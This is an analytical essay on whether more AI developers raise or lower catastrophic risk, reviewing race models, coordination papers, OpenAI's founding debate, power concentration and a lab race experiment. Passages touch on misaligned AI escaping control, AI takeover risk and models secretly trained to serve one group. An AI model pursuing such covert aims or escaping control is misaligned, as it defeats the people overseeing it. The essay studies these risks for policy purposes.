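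A catastrophe at any developer wipes out all of them. If there is none, each developer keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. Arriving first makes a developer more likely to win the prize but does not guarantee it. Each month of head start raises a developer's odds against a given rival by a proportion κ. With Gan's κ of 7.5 per cent a month, a developer that is a year ahead of both of its two rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are level.

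Now suppose there are *N* equal developers, and one of them considers arriving a month later while the others carry on as before. It weighs three effects on its expected wealth:

1. Its own work becomes less dangerous. Since it accounts for only one *N*th of the industry's hazard, the delay lowers the total by *V*/*N*.
2. It receives its money a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate *r*.
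3. It is less likely to win the prize. Its chance was 1/*N*, and a month's delay lowers that by κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². Multiplying by Π, and dividing by the *B* + Π/*N* that the developer expected to have, gives a proportional loss of κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

The developer accepts the month if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Multiplying through by *N* gives Gan's result:

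*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

If a rule delays every developer by the same month, the whole reduction *V* counts and nobody's odds of winning the prize change. The developers as a group therefore accept the delay whenever *V* ≥ *r*. Setting *N* = 1 in the formula gives the same condition for a single developer with no rivals.

Gan sets *r* at 0.25 per cent a month and the prize at three times *B*, so π is 3/(3 + *N*). For two developers, the hurdle is 2 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 1 × 0.6, or 5.0 per cent. The table gives the hurdles for other numbers of developers, along with the speeds and risks Gan calculates from them.

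| | π | *Nr* | κ(*N* − 1)π | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 0.60 | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers | 0.50 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers | 0.43 | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | | | | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

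An added developer raises the hurdle in two ways. Each developer bears a smaller share of the danger its own speed creates, and each has one more rival to take the prize from. The second effect is much larger here. At the pace three racing developers settle on, another month's delay by all of them would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 per cent, but none of them would gain by delaying alone.

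A developer that spends only 0.06 per cent of its computing power on capability still makes progress, because its computing power doubles every half-year. Over 69 months that power grows nearly 3,000-fold, so by the end 0.06 per cent of it is more than all the computing power the developer started with. If a common rule could delay arrival by only 12 months, the best one would reduce the risk to 47 per cent. That is still lower than the risk if one of the three developers were removed and the other two raced.

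### What the figures rest on

These percentages are the consequences of a scenario, not estimates of the real risk. Gan takes the 18-month takeoff and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which based them on judgement. He then chooses κ so that three racing developers will spend half their computing power on capability. The row for three developers is therefore mostly an assumption, and the model's contribution is to say how the other rows would differ from it. (Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says that he checked all of its output.)

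Nobody has measured κ for the AI industry, and the results are sensitive to it. With three racing developers, the chance of catastrophe is 49 per cent if a head start is half as decisive as Gan supposes, and 81 per cent if it is twice as decisive. That 81 per cent is also the figure for four or five developers, because in all these cases the developers are already spending everything they can on capability.

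The baseline also assumes that extra developers don't add danger by themselves, so four developers going at a certain speed are together exactly as dangerous as two going at that speed. Gan uses this assumption to isolate the effect of competition, but it is hard to believe if each developer is training its own untested systems.

He therefore also tries a version in which each developer adds a fixed amount of danger. The hurdle is then 7.5 per cent for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five, so beyond three developers each one slows down a little. The total risk still rises with each added developer, up to the five he calculates. Developers go equally fast in groups of two and five because the hurdle is the same, but the cumulative hazard is two and a half times as high with five because there are more of them. An added developer can thus increase the total risk even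 when it makes every other developer more careful.

The conflict between racing and coordination is much milder if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent. A common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8 per cent, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The hurdle for three racing developers falls to 1.7 per cent, which is 6.9 times the hurdle under a common rule instead of 33 times.

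The share of the extra risk that comes from the contest for the prize also changes, from 65 per cent in the 75 per cent scenario to 44 per cent in the 25 per cent one. Gan estimates this share by removing the prize's dependence on speed and measuring how far the risk falls. The size of the fall depends on whether he does this before or after making each developer count all the danger it creates, so he averages the two results.

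Even 25 per cent may be too high. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, though he argues that it should be higher in a world where AI is already improving itself at full speed. Below about 12 per cent, his method of choosing κ no longer works, because discounting and the shared danger would push developers past the assumed speed even without a prize.

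Safer technology reduces risk less when developers can choose their speed, because they respond by speeding up. If developers learned 25 per cent more from safety research each month, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at their original pace, but only to 66 per cent once they sped up.

### One careful company

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off. Gan finds a weaker response. If one of three developers cuts its capability research to the 0.06 per cent that a common rule would require, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it bound all three.

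Milder restraint is about as effective in relative terms. A developer that limits itself to 10 per cent lowers the risk to 68 per cent, whereas the same limit on all three developers would lower it to 52 per cent. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on audits that does not limit any company's speed.

When one developer slows down slightly, its rivals may even speed up. The prize becomes easier for them to win, so each expects to own more and has more to lose in a catastrophe, but overtaking the remaining rivals may also become more worthwhile. In Gan's model, rivals slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times as large as *B*, and speed up if it is less. With two developers, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize has to be more than three times *B* for rivals to slow down, and with four,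 more than eight times. On these assumptions, a unilateral pledge to slow down is more likely to make rivals speed up when there are more developers.

An 18-point fall in the risk of catastrophe would still be an enormous achievement for one company. But in the model, the company gives up much of its chance of winning to achieve it, and its share of the benefit does not make up for that loss. A board that followed Gan's formula would never choose this, but one with a binding duty to the public might, which is one reason the legal structures of OpenAI and Anthropic matter.

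### When rivals hold back together

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If both men meant it, each company might slow down if it could rely on the others to do the same.

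Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies interested only in profit would do this without government help. In their model, each company can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed, and can see what the other has done. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*, measured as a fraction of full speed. There is no danger as long as neither company's AI is ahead of safety knowledge. Once the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

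Instead of racing, a company can pace, which here means developing AI no faster than safety knowledge advances. Its profits rise at rate α as its own AI improves at full speed, and fall at a lower rate β as its rival's AI improves. The outcome depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α.

Suppose that going at full speed adds 10 per cent a year to a company's profits, that a rival at full speed takes away 6 per cent, and that safety knowledge advances half as fast as AI can. Profits would grow by 4 per cent a year if two companies both raced, and by 2 per cent if both kept pace with safety knowledge.

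- If racing carries a hazard of less than 2 per cent a year, the extra growth is worth the danger even to the two companies together, and lasting restraint is impossible.
- Between 2 and 5 per cent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The companies would earn more by pacing, but a company that expects its rival to race will race too.
- Above 5 per cent, unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium. A company in the lead can gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the pause costs it 5 per cent a year in growth and saves it from a greater danger.

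In the middle range, two companies can sustain restraint if each paces as long as both always have, and both race forever once either breaks away. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits, so this works even if neither company cares about the public. Restraint would be easier if the companies also cared about harm to other people. Faster progress in safety and more patient companies also make pacing easier to sustain.

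Reaching that outcome from today's position could be harder. When one company is ahead, it has to hold back while the other catches up, and if AI is already far ahead of safety knowledge, the leader does better to keep racing despite the danger. In the paper's example of successful pacing, the leader starts exactly level with safety knowledge. Few people who worry about advanced AI would say this describes 2026.

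Secrecy makes pacing harder still. Companies train and use models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn only after a delay that a company has broken away, and the company builds up a lead in the meantime. In the example above, with a discount rate of 5 per cent, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can survive a delay of nearly 12 years if the hazard is 3 per cent a year, but only about 13 months if it is 2.1 per cent. If profits, risks and discounting all moved ten times as fast, which may be closer to the AI industry, these limits would be ten times shorter. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay.

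In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a company that stops cannot restart. If each company can see immediately that the other has stopped, competition advances AI only to a limited extent. If they find out only after a delay, each would prefer the other to stop first, and with a long enough delay the two may race until disaster is certain. The same thing happens if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop under any circumstances.

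Both papers study two companies, and ten might not do as well. Fudenberg and Koh note that the limit under perfect monitoring holds for any number of companies, because each one that stops knows that the rest will see it. Distrust is more of a problem. If any given company has a 10 per cent chance of never stopping, the chance of facing at least one such rival is 10 per cent with one rival, 27 per cent with three and 61 per cent with nine. Each added developer would also be one more company for the others to watch.

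*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that when companies verify each other's research, the race slows during development but becomes less stable in the final stage, when one company may be about to pull ahead. If so, monitoring may be least reliable when the stakes are highest.

### Which assumptions decide the answer

In all of these models, a developer gains from being ahead and bears only part of the harm it may cause. Competing developers therefore often go faster or take less care than they would choose as a group, even if they all understand the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, competitors never stop earlier than a monopolist would. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find a partial exception in *AI Safety and Competition*, where companies may also hold back too long in order to learn from their rivals' experiments.

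The harm an added developer does depends heavily on who can cause the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the most advanced company can, so in both models a newcomer that is far behind matters only if it makes the leaders hurry. Gan assumes that each developer poses its own danger, so a newcomer adds risk whether or not anyone reacts to it. The right assumption may differ from one danger to another. An uncontrollable system may have to be at the frontier, but a company well behind the frontier could build a model good enough to help someone make a biological weapon.

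The value of being first matters just as much. If customers can easily switch to a better model that arrives six months later, κ is small and there is not much of a race, but κ is very large if the first company to automate AI research pulls permanently ahead. Gan finds that the race would end if every developer published its discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead.

It also matters where a new developer's resources come from. In the short run, chips and experienced researchers are scarce, so a new developer may have to take them from existing companies, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume. Over several years, new investors can pay for more chips and more training, which is closer to Gan's assumption. More developers increase the risk in both models, but breaking up a large company divides existing resources, while subsidising a new entrant may add to them.

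The models disagree most about the effect of openness between rivals. When teams choose their precautions only once, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing more about rivals tends to increase the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same knowledge makes restraint possible, because a company can respond to a rival's restraint with its own and to a breach by racing. Frontier developers release models every few months and watch each other closely, so their situation is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. But they can only respond to what they can see, and a company may learn from a published benchmark score how far behind it is without learning how careful its rival has been.

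Gan assumes that all developers are identical, and Armstrong and colleagues let them differ only in skill. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider a newcomer with different aims. They find that a government-sponsored project that put safety before speed could improve the outcome, partly by encouraging private companies to be more cautious. So a race model can support adding a developer, but the case then depends on how the newcomer behaves rather than on the larger number of developers.

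## The case for many and different developers, and the objections

In most race models, adding a developer makes AI less safe because it gives the others a reason to hurry. People who want more developers tend to worry about what one developer might do if it alone had the most powerful technology in the world, which these models leave out. This worry motivated OpenAI's founders to start it.

### OpenAI's founding argument

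In a May 2015 email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. That December the two became co-chairs of a new nonprofit, OpenAI. OpenAI (2015) said in its founding announcement that it would encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. It also said that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and that as many people as possible should have it.

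The announcement originally included the word "safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted it with the phrase "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording. The version on OpenAI's website today reads only "as possible".

The journalist Steven Levy asked the two founders whether they would be giving their technology to Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and that together they keep the bad ones in check. He expected many AIs to do the same. Nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. His answer assumes that the many AIs would be roughly equal in strength and that the good ones could stop an attack in time.

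### Alexander's reply

Six days after the announcement, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that the founders were protecting people from the smaller danger. He imagines that the leading thinkers of the 1920s foresee the atomic bomb and fear that one country will monopolise it. They invent a version that anyone can make from car parts, and they post the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but a bomb built slightly wrong blows up half the planet, and within a week the whole planet is destroyed.

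In Alexander's version of the AI race, Dr. Good tests her system until she is confident it is safe, while Dr. Amoral moves faster by skipping the tests. Dr. Good can still win if the best researchers join her and put her far enough ahead to have time for testing. But if she publishes everything she learns, Dr. Amoral or anyone equally careless can download it and switch the system on while she is still testing.

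Alexander says his argument depends on two assumptions. One is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it too quickly for many comparable AIs to balance one another. The other is that very capable AI is hard to control. If AI improves slowly and does what its users want, he agrees that it matters who has it and that OpenAI's approach makes the most sense. Even in that case, he thinks the founders exaggerate the danger of monopoly, since governments can break up companies and competitors eventually overtook Microsoft.

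OpenAI soon accepted part of this. Early in 2016 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and Altman about the essay. In the passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Sutskever says that if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He thought it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, although sharing everything was still the right short-term strategy for recruiting. Musk replied "Yup", according to emails that OpenAI (2024) released after he sued the company.

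So far AI has advanced gradually enough for several companies to stay close together, which looks more like Altman's picture than Alexander's. But Alexander was mostly worried about a later stage, when AI might improve very quickly, and ten years of competition between weaker systems don't settle what would happen then.

### Rivals as critics

One argument for having several developers is that they monitor each other. In Forethought's analysis of a merger between Western projects, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out that competitors have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible. With a single project, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Hadshar and Davidson are particularly concerned about secret loyalties, where someone trains an AI to covertly serve one person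 or group. A rival's researchers might detect this, but in a single project the only people able to detect it might be colleagues of whoever arranged it.

A careful developer can also influence other developers. If its experiments showed that ordinary training produces models that seek power, its rivals and their governments would find the result hard to ignore. If it found a safe way to build advanced AI and still made money, its rivals could no longer claim that they couldn't afford safety.

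Rivals mostly see finished products, which weakens this argument. They can test a model that is on sale, but they don't see how it was trained, and they can't test a model that a company uses only internally. A company may also keep a safety technique secret if it makes the product better. Very few people could check a technical argument that one company's AI is trustworthy and another's is not, so even if competition gives companies a reason to look responsible, customers would have to rely on a regulator or a government safety institute to tell whether they are.

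Even if scrutiny works well, it doesn't obviously require many developers. Two or three capable rivals could find most of the problems that ten would.

### Keeping any one group from taking control

Hadshar and Davidson oppose a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have all the resources now divided among several. It could keep its best systems for itself, and the rest of the world would fall further behind. It would also become more entangled with the American government. They note that there is only one president, so the government can be much closer to one project than to each of five. They fear that this would make a coup easier and, in the extreme case, a permanent dictatorship.

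Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring formal limits once it had enormous power, and say they have seen no plan that comes close to answering this.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning school fast.ai, makes a related argument against licensing. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was responding to a proposal for safety standards on advanced models, many of whose authors had connections to OpenAI and Google. He reasons as follows:

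1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that it will never be used for harm.
2. A regulator who insists on safety can therefore only let the public use the model through a narrow service, such as a chatbot.
3. People inside the company still have the full model, which is far more powerful than the service.
4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, everyone who wants money or power will try to get the full model too, by building one, stealing one or taking over the organisation that has it.

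He thinks the outcome is a society in which only the very rich and the unscrupulous have the best technology, and the licensing board may be the most powerful group in the world. He would regulate risky uses of AI but not its development.

Howard's worry about unequal access doesn't depend on his practical claims, some of which have held up poorly. He expected restrictions on computing power to be unenforceable because volunteers could link their gaming computers to train large models. Three years later, the Decentralization Research Center's map still listed frontier-scale training among the concentrated parts of the industry. He also says that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But companies use their models internally while still developing them, and a model that can act on a computer could do damage during a test.

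Having several developers does not guarantee that power stays divided. If one of them automates AI research first, it may pull so far ahead that the others no longer matter. Hadshar and Davidson think governments could prevent this by supervising the leader closely, by making it offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or by making it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power. All three measures need a government willing and able to overrule the leader, so they do not rely on competition alone to keep power divided.

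The comparison also depends on how likely a catastrophe from misaligned AI is, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Hadshar and Davidson put the probability at under 10 per cent. They say a high enough risk of AI takeover could outweigh their concern about power, though they doubt it does. Alexander thought it did. He preferred constitutional government to rule by the head of Google, but considered either much better than extinction.

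A merger in the West would also affect the race with China. Pooling all the Western chips might put the United States further ahead and give it time to slow down at a dangerous moment. Or China might respond with its own merger and try harder to steal American models, leaving the gap no wider. Hadshar and Davidson could not say which was more likely in general, but their best guess was that the race would intensify.

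### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

If everyone has powerful AI, defenders have it as well as attackers. Howard asks whether people would feel safer if the world's best experts on computer security and biological weapons could all study the full models, or if only a handful of employees at one company could. Most people are not criminals, and he thinks most of them would use AI to create and protect.

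Well-meaning people with AI can protect against a few malicious ones only where defence is reasonably easy. A thousand of them can find and fix many software faults before one criminal exploits them. But even a far larger number may not be able to protect eight billion people from one person who releases an engineered virus.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts this objection and builds his position around it. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier without giving a central authority more power. He criticises enthusiasts for decentralised AI who neglect defence. Where attack is easier than defence, he says, either catastrophe is a constant risk or someone offers to protect everybody and stays in charge permanently. Spreading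 AI widely could then concentrate power, which it was supposed to prevent.

His example is a pandemic in 2042 that might have been five times worse than Covid. Air filters in most buildings have already reduced transmission. Cheap personal devices can detect the virus in the air, and people put on a mask when theirs beeps. If 60 per cent of people follow these simple rules, each infected person infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. Nobody has to order a lockdown, and it doesn't matter much whether the people in charge are competent.

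Buterin doubts that they would be. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #27*, which summarised his earlier essay from 2023, he is also wary of moving AI from private laboratories to governments because rulers such as Stalin and Mao deliberately caused many of history's worst catastrophes.

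Buterin says the criticism he found most compelling was that defences may take too long to build. Fitting air filters in most of the world's buildings could take decades, and if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, the defences won't be ready. People have repaired damage from earlier technologies, such as the hole in the ozone layer, but they had years to notice it, and nobody could repair a disaster that killed everyone.

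His first answer is legal liability for harm. It would fall mainly on users, but also on the companies that develop or offer AI, because many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe. He would consider extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over in causing a catastrophe. A hospital or data centre that might have to pay for harm done with its hijacked machines would have a strong reason to secure them beforehand.

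If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. To keep running, industrial AI chips would need a weekly digital signature from each of three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for all such chips or for none, so the bodies couldn't switch off one country's or company's chips and spare another's.

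This is a striking proposal from an advocate of decentralisation, because it gives three organisations control over most of the world's AI. Buterin limits their power by dividing it and by leaving ordinary consumer hardware alone. But any one of the three could stop all the AI under their control by refusing to sign, which helps safety in an emergency but is a problem if that organisation is corrupt or being blackmailed.

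### If every discovery were public

Alexander expected openness to make a race more dangerous, but in one special case of Gan's model, openness ends the race. In that case, every developer immediately publishes every discovery about capabilities, so nobody can get ahead.

Sharing also changes how much of the danger each developer takes into account. When one of three secretive developers does enough extra research to finish a month sooner, it gets its money a month sooner, but only its own third of the industry becomes more dangerous. If all discoveries are shared, the same research brings all three developers forward by a third of a month and makes all three a little more dangerous. The developer's reward for speed falls to a third of what it was, while the total danger it adds stays the same. The developer therefore chooses the same balance between speed and danger that a common rule would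 set for the whole industry.

The developers then slow down as much as they would under such a rule, and the chance of catastrophe is 6 per cent on Gan's figures. If the prize no longer depended on speed but discoveries stayed secret, the chance would be 12 per cent.

Gan gives three reasons why real publication falls short of this:

- A developer that publishes late keeps a head start in the meantime. At the rate he assumes, a lead of three months raises its odds of winning the prize against any one rival by about 25 per cent.
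- Developers keep some research private, and each can still get ahead with the part it doesn't share.
- Published discoveries also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

Foreign rivals are one version of Alexander's Dr. Amoral, who reads everything and shares nothing. Gan's model has no such developer, because all of its developers are identical. It also covers only AI that escapes its developers' control, not criminals who use published discoveries. It is therefore not a general argument for openness, and it has little bearing on a company that releases one AI model's weights while keeping its newest methods secret.

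### Different methods and shared mistakes

Developers that use the same method can share its flaws, and Choi and colleagues show that similarity can also make them more likely to rush. In their model, two companies each have an AI technology that may be unsafe. Each can deploy it now, or test it privately and decide later. Deployment reveals whether the technology is safe, while private tests can be less reliable. If a deployed technology is unsafe, it harms society, and the company withdraws it and pays for only part of the damage. A company that deploys first gets a larger market share than a rival that follows.

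A company that deploys first takes customers from its rival only if both technologies prove safe, since otherwise at least one company has nothing to sell. Suppose each technology has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. Both are safe 64 per cent of the time if their flaws are independent, and 80 per cent of the time if they share every flaw. A head start therefore wins customers from the rival a quarter more often when the companies use the same methods, so each is more tempted to deploy before it has finished testing.

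Companies with similar technologies can also wait too long to deploy, because each can learn about its own technology by watching its rival's. In the model, as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, companies go from rushing to waiting too long for each other to try it. If it is riskier still, neither deploys at first, which is also what they would choose if they decided together.

Choi and colleagues recommend reducing the reward for being first and the similarity between developers, but admit that governments have few ways of doing either. Their result supports diversity among developers, but not a larger number of them, because the model includes only two companies. The model also fits a faulty product better than an irreversible catastrophe, because it assumes a company can always withdraw a technology before the technology does further harm.

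Cimpeanu and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, studied how differences in participants' influence affect safety. In their simulations, many participants choose between working safely and cutting corners, and they tend to copy whichever of their connections are doing well. Private and common interests conflict much less when a few participants have a great many connections and most have only a few than when all are equally connected. The researchers suggest that regulators could influence everyone by concentrating on a small minority. Because the network that helps is very unequal, the result is an odd argument for spreading power evenly, though people sometimes cite results of this kind in favour of diversity.

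### One failure or one success

Whether more developers help depends on whether one failure is enough to cause disaster or one success is enough to prevent it. If each of *n* developers has an independent chance *p* of doing something, the chance that at least one of them does it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose each of five developers has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 23 per cent. Suppose instead that the world is safe if any of the five finds a reliable way to control advanced AI, and that each has a 20 per cent chance of finding one. The chance that they all fail is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, so the chance of success is about 67 per cent.

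| | One developer | Five independent developers | Five that always fail or succeed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone causes a disaster (5% each) | 5% | 23% | 5% |
| Someone finds a solution (20% each) | 20% | 67% | 20% |
| All services fail on the same day (5% each) | 5% | About 1 in 3 million | 5% |

Perfect correlation makes the five developers equivalent to one, which removes both the benefit of five attempts at a solution and the added danger of five possible sources of disaster. Diversity is therefore harmful in the first row and helpful in the other two. Real developers are somewhere between independent and perfectly correlated, and a later section covers measurements of how often their models fail together.

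Dangers of the first kind include an AI that nobody can stop once it escapes and a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. If there were five developers instead of one, each would have to reduce its own risk of causing such a disaster from 5 to about 1 per cent just to keep the total risk at about 5 per cent.

Discoveries that can be shared belong in the second row. If one developer proves that a training method is dangerous, or designs a vaccine, everyone can benefit, but only if that developer shares the discovery and the others use it.

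The third row covers failures that customers can work around by switching systems. Choi and colleagues mention hospitals and banks that all rely on a few AI systems, so that a single bug could disrupt them all at once. With five unrelated systems, failures happen more often, but another system is nearly always working.

A seizure of power doesn't fit neatly into any of the rows. One strong rival may be enough to prevent it, but each additional developer is another organisation that might attempt it.

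The figures assume that a developer's chance of finding a solution doesn't depend on how many other developers there are. If five companies merged, their researchers would work together with five times the computing power, and the merged company might have a much better chance than any of them had alone. It would need a 67 per cent chance to match five independent attempts. Whether it would reach that is a matter of judgement, because some problems are solved by a large coordinated effort and others by someone having an unusual idea.

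### Drawing from an urn

One argument against adding projects uses Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing which colours are deadly. Every project that builds a very capable AI draws a ball, and the AI may turn out to be aligned or misaligned. If destroying is easier than protecting, a misaligned AI does more harm than an aligned one can undo, and having the aligned one three months earlier doesn't help much. The sensible policy is then to improve the odds through research and to draw as rarely as possible. This is the case in the first row of the table, and it applies even if nobody is racing. Racing increases the danger because companies in a hurry draw more often and take less care each time.

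Defenders of having several projects can reply that this also produces more good AIs. If a single project has a 40 per cent chance of having solved the control problem, there is a 60 per cent chance that the world's only advanced AI is misaligned. If there are five projects and two have solved it, some of the AIs are certainly misaligned, but two are trustworthy and might detect and contain the others. Which situation is better depends almost entirely on whether the trustworthy AIs can contain the misaligned ones.

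Whether more developers make AI safer may depend on how capable AI is. As long as a misaligned system can do only limited damage, extra attempts are useful because people can learn from one developer's mistakes and copy another's successes. Once a single system could design a weapon that could kill most people, one failure would outweigh any number of successes. Someone could therefore reasonably want many developers now and few later, although it would be hard to persuade the extra ones to stop.

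In the urn analogy, the danger depends on how many untested systems people build, so the number of companies is a rough measure of it. One company that trains a new frontier model every month draws from the urn more often than four companies that each train two a year.

Having more developers can also make it more likely that a model is stolen. If spies have a 50 per cent chance of stealing a single project's model, and a one-in-three chance against each of three smaller projects because they have to divide their efforts, they have a 70 per cent chance of stealing at least one. Hadshar and Davidson agree that a merged project would be harder to steal from, but they think it would also attract more determined thieves, and they don't know which effect is larger.

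### When developers disagree about the danger

More developers can also increase the risk through honest disagreement. Suppose five companies could each release the same dangerous model. All five are careful, but each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one releases it is then 41 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The decision falls to whoever is most optimistic, and a larger group is likely to include someone more optimistic.

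Unlike the urn, where each system carries its own risk, the unilateralist's curse may involve only one risk, which is equally large whoever acts. The trouble comes from differences in judgement. The curse applies to any decision that one developer can take for everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery or releasing the weights of a powerful model, which nobody can take back once thousands of people have downloaded them.

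Differences of judgement become an advantage if the companies decide together. If three of the five had to agree before anyone released the model, the chance of a wrong release would fall to about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for one company deciding alone. This works only if the companies judge independently. If they all relied on the same misleading test, the risk would be 10 per cent under either rule.

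Hadshar and Davidson suggest a similar arrangement, in which several projects would continue to compete but each would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable AI. That would keep much of the protection against a single project's power while preventing the most optimistic company from deciding for everyone. It would also create the kind of licensing board that Howard feared. If the board refused newcomers and approved established companies, the industry could end up with fewer developers than it started with.

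## Experiments on competition, and studies of other industries

Race models assume that developers take less care when a rival might overtake them. Researchers can test this on a small scale by paying people to compete, and they can study industries where companies have had to choose between money and safety for decades. Wanting profit, being short of money and having many competitors can have quite different effects, and it is often hard to tell which of these a study measures.

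### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and put them in pairs. Each player ran a company in a technology race against the other, under these rules:

1. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps.
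2. Each round also pays a little. Two Safe players earn 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
3. The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth onwards, each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the average race lasts nine.
4. The player who has gone further wins 100 units, worth £2. Players who finish level split the prize.
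5. A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

These rules imply the following average earnings for one player in a nine-round race.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
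| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe, against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

Two players who always choose Safe do reasonably well, but either could take the whole prize with a single Unsafe move, at little risk even in the 90 per cent version. If both always choose Unsafe, they end up much poorer in the two riskier versions but lose nothing in the 10 per cent version, which is therefore hardly a dilemma.

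Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also predicted that a player's taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how often that player chose Unsafe. But players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gambles did not predict how often they did so. One possible reason the level of risk mattered so little, based on the table, is that raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent lowers the expected payoff by less than 4 units for a player planning a single Unsafe move.

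Players chose Unsafe more often in the 10 per cent version (64 per cent of the time), but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis took nationality and other characteristics into account. The researchers added this version after seeing how people behaved in the other two, and the mix of players was different. More than two-thirds were South African, compared with less than a quarter in the 60 per cent version.

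The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players followed their rivals. If a rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so next were about 2.3 times as high, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent. Some of this may be because certain pairs were more reckless than others from the start. In an analysis that gives each pair its own average, the odds were only 1.3 times as high for a player who had just chosen Safe, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

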